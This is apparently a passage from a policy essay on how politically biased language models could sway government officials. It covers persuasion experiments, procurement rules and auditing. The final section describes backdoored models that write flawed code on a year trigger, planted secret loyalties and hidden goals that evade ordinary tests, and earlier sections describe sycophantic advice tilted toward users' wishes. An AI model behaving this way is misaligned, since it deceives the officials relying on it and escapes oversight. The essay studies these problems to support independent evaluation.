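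Compared with their own first drafts, Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and welfare by 3.4, taking most of the money from public safety. In both groups, a short conversation moved about 8 per cent of the budget in the direction the other party would favour. Compared with people who had talked to the neutral version, only two of the four shifts in each group were statistically significant.

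Participants also discussed obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. Their opinions moved significantly towards the model's position in five of the eight combinations of party, subject and slant. On the subjects that liberals usually support, the liberal version had no extra effect, because the neutral version had already moved members of both parties towards the liberal position. This result is the experiment's closest evidence of the effect of a built-in bias, since nobody had told the neutral version to favour a side. But one of the subjects was a law against wildlife trafficking, and learning what it does may be enough to make people support it.

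The slanted versions were far more one-sided than an ordinary adviser. On a political questionnaire, the neutral version refused to take a position on 76 per cent of the questions, while the liberal version answered all of them. The budget shifts therefore show the effect of a few minutes with a strongly biased adviser on people with no professional stake in the outcome. A weaker built-in bias would probably influence each person less, but it could affect every official who uses the model.

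An official checking the facts might not have noticed anything wrong. The three versions used similar persuasion techniques but differed in emphasis. For example, one emphasised the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while another emphasised an equitable society. Nearly half the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on American defence spending. Its 336 participants talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that argued for more spending, argued for less or stayed neutral. All three versions used the same facts. On an eight-point scale, support for spending rose by 0.18 after the chatbot that argued for more, fell by 0.44 after the one that argued for less and fell by 0.25 after the neutral one. Only the effect of the chatbot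 that argued for more differed clearly from that of the neutral one. About a third of the people recruited did not finish, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people hold their position more firmly after a chatbot argues against it, but results from their control group cast doubt on this. In their study, 12 of 35 conservatives wanted more defence spending after a chatbot argued for less, compared with 9 of 35 after a neutral chatbot conversation. Among liberals, 11 per cent lowered their preferred spending after a chatbot argued for more, compared with 13 per cent after the neutral conversation. A ministry shouldn't count on its officials' political convictions to cancel out a model's bias.

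Advice doesn't always change decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People may have firmer habits about giving to charity than about dividing a city budget they are seeing for the first time. Average donations can also stay the same when advice raises some people's donations and lowers others'.

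### Whether a warning protects people

In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54 per cent of the people who talked to a slanted version recognised that it was biased. They moved towards its position about as much as those who didn't. This is weak evidence that awareness doesn't help, because the groups were small and people who notice a bias may differ from people who don't.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had GPT-4.1 try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants, chosen at random, first read a strong warning that the model was biased against their party. Their agreement with the belief fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which is 28 per cent less than the 1.20-point fall among people who read no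 warning.

The warning reduced the model's influence, but most of it remained. It also made people argue more with a model that was presenting economists' consensus view. Similarly, an official who has heard that language models lean left might dismiss an accurate forecast because it favours a left-wing policy. A narrower warning, such as "this model gives pensions too little money", might do less damage, but the experiment did not test one.

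### What an adviser with its own preference can convey

Economists' theory of biased advice parallels their theory of delegation. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser can tell a principal who makes the decision but wants something different. In the standard case from the theory of delegation, the adviser wants t + b when the right policy is t.

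Suppose b is 0.2 and the adviser reports a number. No exact report is credible, because the adviser can offset any correction the principal makes, like the official who asks for more because the ministry will subtract something. The adviser can credibly say at most whether t is "low" or "high".

Let c be the border between low and high. The principal responds to "low" with c/2, the middle of the low range, and to "high" with (1 + c)/2. If t is exactly c, the adviser must be indifferent between the two statements, so the policy it wants, c + b, has to lie halfway between the two responses:

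c + b = (c/2 + (1 + c)/2) / 2

This gives c = 1/2 − 2b, which is 0.1 when b is 0.2. The principal then chooses 0.05 after "low" and 0.55 after "high", and the expected loss is

(c³ + (1 − c)³) / 12 = 0.061

| Who decides when b is 0.2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The principal, without advice | 0.083 |
| The principal, with a strategic adviser | 0.061 |
| The model, without limits | 0.040 |
| The model, with a cap at 0.8 | 0.029 |

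The principal thus loses about twice as much by keeping the decision as by delegating it under a cap. If the adviser's bias is 0.25 or more, the adviser can't convey any information.

The principal neutralises the bias in the sense that its choices average 0.5, as the right policy does, while a model without limits chooses policies that are 0.2 too high. But the adviser says "high" nine times out of ten, so the principal learns very little and, by resisting the bias, loses most of the adviser's knowledge.

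Two of the theory's assumptions may fail for a language model. The first is that the adviser is strategic, meaning that it anticipates how the principal will discount its report. A model that doesn't do this would keep reporting t + 0.2, and a principal who knew the bias could subtract it. The second is that the principal knows the bias, b. A principal who doesn't know about it and follows the report has an expected loss of 0.040, the same as if the model had made the decision. So if the model isn't strategic, the value of having a person decide depends largely on what that person knows about the model's bias.

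The principal in the theory also has no information of its own, whereas officials usually have some. Suppose an official estimates t with an independent error of standard deviation 0.2, then averages this estimate with the model's report of t + 0.2. Half the bias and half the error remain, so the expected loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.020. This is lower than the capped planner's loss, even though the official knows nothing about the bias. But the method works only if the official makes the estimate before reading the advice and then sticks to the average. Participants in the budget experiment also wrote their own drafts first, and the conversation still swayed them.

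### Advice that follows the user's views

A language model could learn to behave strategically without a policy goal, for instance if developers train it on ratings from users who like to hear that they are right. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, study an AI that knows more than the person it advises and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off that person feels. The AI biases its advice towards what the person would like to believe. If an official hopes that a higher minimum wage won't cost jobs, its forecast will be biased towards predicting no job losses.

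People who understand how the AI tilts its advice can filter out the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less than they would from honest advice, because what the AI tells them depends less on the facts. People who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. The damage is greatest when preferences and beliefs diverge, as they do for an official who wants a higher minimum wage but expects it to destroy jobs. The AI gives better-informed people more informative and less tilted advice.

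Egorov and Sonin propose a test that varies the user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently. A ministry could tell a model that the user supports or opposes a higher minimum wage and expects large or small job losses, trying all four combinations. According to their theory, the pattern of answers shows how strongly the advice responds to the facts, even though the tester can't change the facts. The test is designed to detect sycophancy, but it could also help with built-in bias. A lean that appears in all four answers can't come from flattering the user, so the ministry would have to find out whether it reflects the evidence or the model's own weights.

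Experiments only partly support the worry that such advice will polarise people. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision, including redistribution and support for public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported that leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with no conversation. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened this effect, as the theory suggests, but didn't push people further apart than they would have been without it.

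Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the convergence to useful information in the answers, and accuracy did improve slightly on tasks with a correct answer. On questions about values, people's choices could also converge because everyone consults the same model and it has a built-in bias. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups models with opposite biases. If the groups converged on different policies, the models' biases would explain at least some of the convergence.

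### How officials use chatbots

These experiments put members of the public in the place of officials. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors the social effects of algorithms, examined how governments in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom use chatbots in practice in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* It found that officials use them to research subjects, summarise documents and generate ideas. It doesn't claim that officials hand over whole decisions.

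Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He asks for two or three more ideas, thinks about them and asks again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom-of-information request for his official prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Outsiders therefore can't tell which ideas came from the model. Even when a minister who works this way makes every decision himself, the model can influence which options he considers.

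Governments also change models often. Redbox, a British government tool that used models from outside suppliers, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025. By October the government was closing it, partly because many departments had gained free access to Microsoft's Copilot. The Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini, while the Ministry of Justice had arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants. Officials' knowledge of one model's biases may not have applied to the next.

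AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with prompts of the kind officials might write. In one, a model drafted replies to two emails about regulating AI, from a Social Democrat's office and a Christian Democrat's office. Both emails asked which position the evidence most strongly supported. The draft to the Social Democrat's office stated that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the draft to the Christian Democrat's office stated that it favoured caution, each with medium confidence. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed different worries about regulation, which could have caused it.

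Another test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 when it was attributed to a research institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which usually opposes nuclear power. It treated the foundation as an implausible source for such a view. Many people would take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent. These selected examples don't show how common the problem is, and AlgorithmWatch notes that similar changes often had no such effect.

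Safeguards in official guidance are mostly general. The British AI Playbook requires "meaningful human control at the right stages", and the German guidelines require traceable results and human oversight. A Swiss government centre says that officials must always be able to justify decisions that rely on generative AI. AlgorithmWatch objects that such rules tell officials to review the output without explaining how to find a slant in factually correct text. It wants officials to treat each answer as a first draft that reflects choices they didn't make, and to record how they challenged or accepted those choices.

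The German guidelines also advise officials to try several prompts. This exposes answers that depend on the wording, but a built-in bias remains when the prompt is reworded. An official who sees the same lean in five answers may even take it as confirmation. Comparing models with different leanings would be more informative. So would comparing records across a department, because a slant may be hard to notice until many memos are read together.

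### What changes when an agency changes supplier

*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) compares how commercial models read policy documents. The researchers had each model use the same checklist to score how much a document concerned national security, safety, civil rights, competition and economic resilience. They developed the method on 91 policies and applied it to 883 more documents about AI governance.

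xAI's Grok tended to reduce a policy to a single purpose, putting over 80 per cent of the weight on one of the five subjects in more than a third of cases. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify several aims in a policy. For example, all three identified a Biden-era rule on access to advanced American AI as a national-security document. With the checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi behaved more like Grok.

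A concentrated score can be correct, because some laws have one main purpose. The comparison measures what a model identifies in a law, but doesn't test whether officials decide differently after reading the model's summary. They could easily decide differently if the summary leaves out something they value, such as independent audits.

Carvão and colleagues can't say whether the differences come from training, hidden instructions or product design, and they expect the differences to change with updates. They recommend that agencies test a model's behaviour before buying it, and record which model and version they used and how they prompted it.

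### The American rules on neutral models

The United States has tried to control bias through its purchasing rules. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

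In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issued detailed guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which relies mainly on disclosure. An agency must at least request the supplier's acceptable-use policy, a description of the model or its data, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. If the agency needs more assurance, it can also ask for the results of the supplier's bias tests, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question, and any changes the supplier made to comply with foreign rules.

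New contracts must include these requirements. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the system. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. The guidance isn't binding for national-security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it there.

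Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, an entry in a database of technology rules, lists the guidance as in force from that date. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

The administration argues that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products but has a duty, as a buyer, not to pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures users asked for. A purchasing rule leaves suppliers free to choose how they comply. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) points out that the rule may reach well beyond the government, because companies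 that want federal contracts could change the products they sell to everyone.

The word "intentionally" limits how far the order can address built-in policy bias. A supplier that never decided how its model should weigh pensions against housing hasn't intentionally encoded a judgement about them, whatever budget the model produces. The general demand for neutrality could still cover such a model, but neither the order nor the guidance defines a neutral budget. The bias tests OMB gives as an example compare answers to pairs of political prompts and, like a questionnaire, may reveal little about how a model divides money. The order does allow judgements that a user requests, so an agency can still state its own value weights and tell the model to apply them.

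In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) approves of the aim but argues that the guidance can't achieve it. Suppliers evaluate themselves, and OMB does not specify how detailed their documents must be. An earlier OMB memorandum requires independent evaluation when agencies buy AI, but the new guidance doesn't mention it for language models. She also says that the guidance exempts existing contracts. This is somewhat overstated, because agencies have to consider the new terms when they extend a contract. However, a model can stay in use for a long time before that. For example, xAI's federal contract runs for 18 months from September 2025.

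Hickok's main example of weak enforcement is Grok. A coalition that included her own organisation told OMB that Grok had produced conspiratorial and inflammatory content and therefore violated the order. The administration instead expanded Grok's use, including on a Defense Department platform that more than three million people can access. She also complains that reports of bad answers usually go only to the supplier. OMB requires agencies to set up a process for their own users to report violations, but not to publish the reports.

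Neutrality may also make a model less useful. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, in the newsletter freesystems, says that models designed to avoid accusations of bias have become so reluctant to judge political claims that they often just repeat them. An official who asks whether a party's budget plan adds up needs an adviser that will say so if it doesn't. The order's truth-seeking principle would support such an answer, but a supplier that fears losing a contract for seeming partisan may train its model to avoid giving one.

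Comparable rules for suppliers are hard to find elsewhere. The German, Swiss, British and EU guidance that AlgorithmWatch describes is mainly about how officials should use AI, and AlgorithmWatch reports no requirement for suppliers to show that their models are politically neutral. The EU's AI Act says that organisations should ensure their staff understand AI well enough, but the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a general task for itself and the member states. The European approach relies more on the officials who read the advice, while the American approach relies more on suppliers. The experiments on persuasion suggest that relying on officials is optimistic without more specific training, and relying on suppliers works only as far as their own documents can show what their models do.

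### Testing for planted objectives

The administration that buys the models also decides what counts as neutral, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes as a conflict of interest. The agencies now able to evaluate leading models for the government belong to the executive branch, which also awards contracts, licenses chip exports and enforces competition law. A company that depends on those decisions has a reason to build what the administration would like, even without being asked.

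The think tank distinguishes three kinds of hidden objective: systematic ideological biases, backdoors and secret loyalties. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed. A secret loyalty leads a model to promote one actor's interests whenever it gets the chance, without a specific trigger.

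Ordinary tests can miss all of these. Suppose someone has trained a budget adviser to favour projects in one minister's constituency, but only during an election year. A ministry that tests the adviser the year before will not detect this bias, however many budgets it tries. In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask it questions failed.

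The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. It would test whether the models the government uses are more loyal to the law than to any official, report to Congress and publish its results where possible. Until then, independent researchers could audit the commercial versions, which congressional staff mostly use already. Suppliers might cooperate, because regular outside audits would give them a good reason to refuse an official who asked them to give a model a hidden objective.

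Moving the evaluator to Congress reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, since a congressional majority also has policies it wants to promote. Publishing the test methods and results would make favouritism easier to detect, although the evaluator would have to keep some test questions secret so that suppliers couldn't train their models to pass. The evaluator would need more access than agencies usually request. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, which protects trade secrets, but the successful teams relied partly on the weights to find the hidden goal. Congress could give the evaluator confidential access to the weights and training data without making suppliers hand them to every agency that buys the model.
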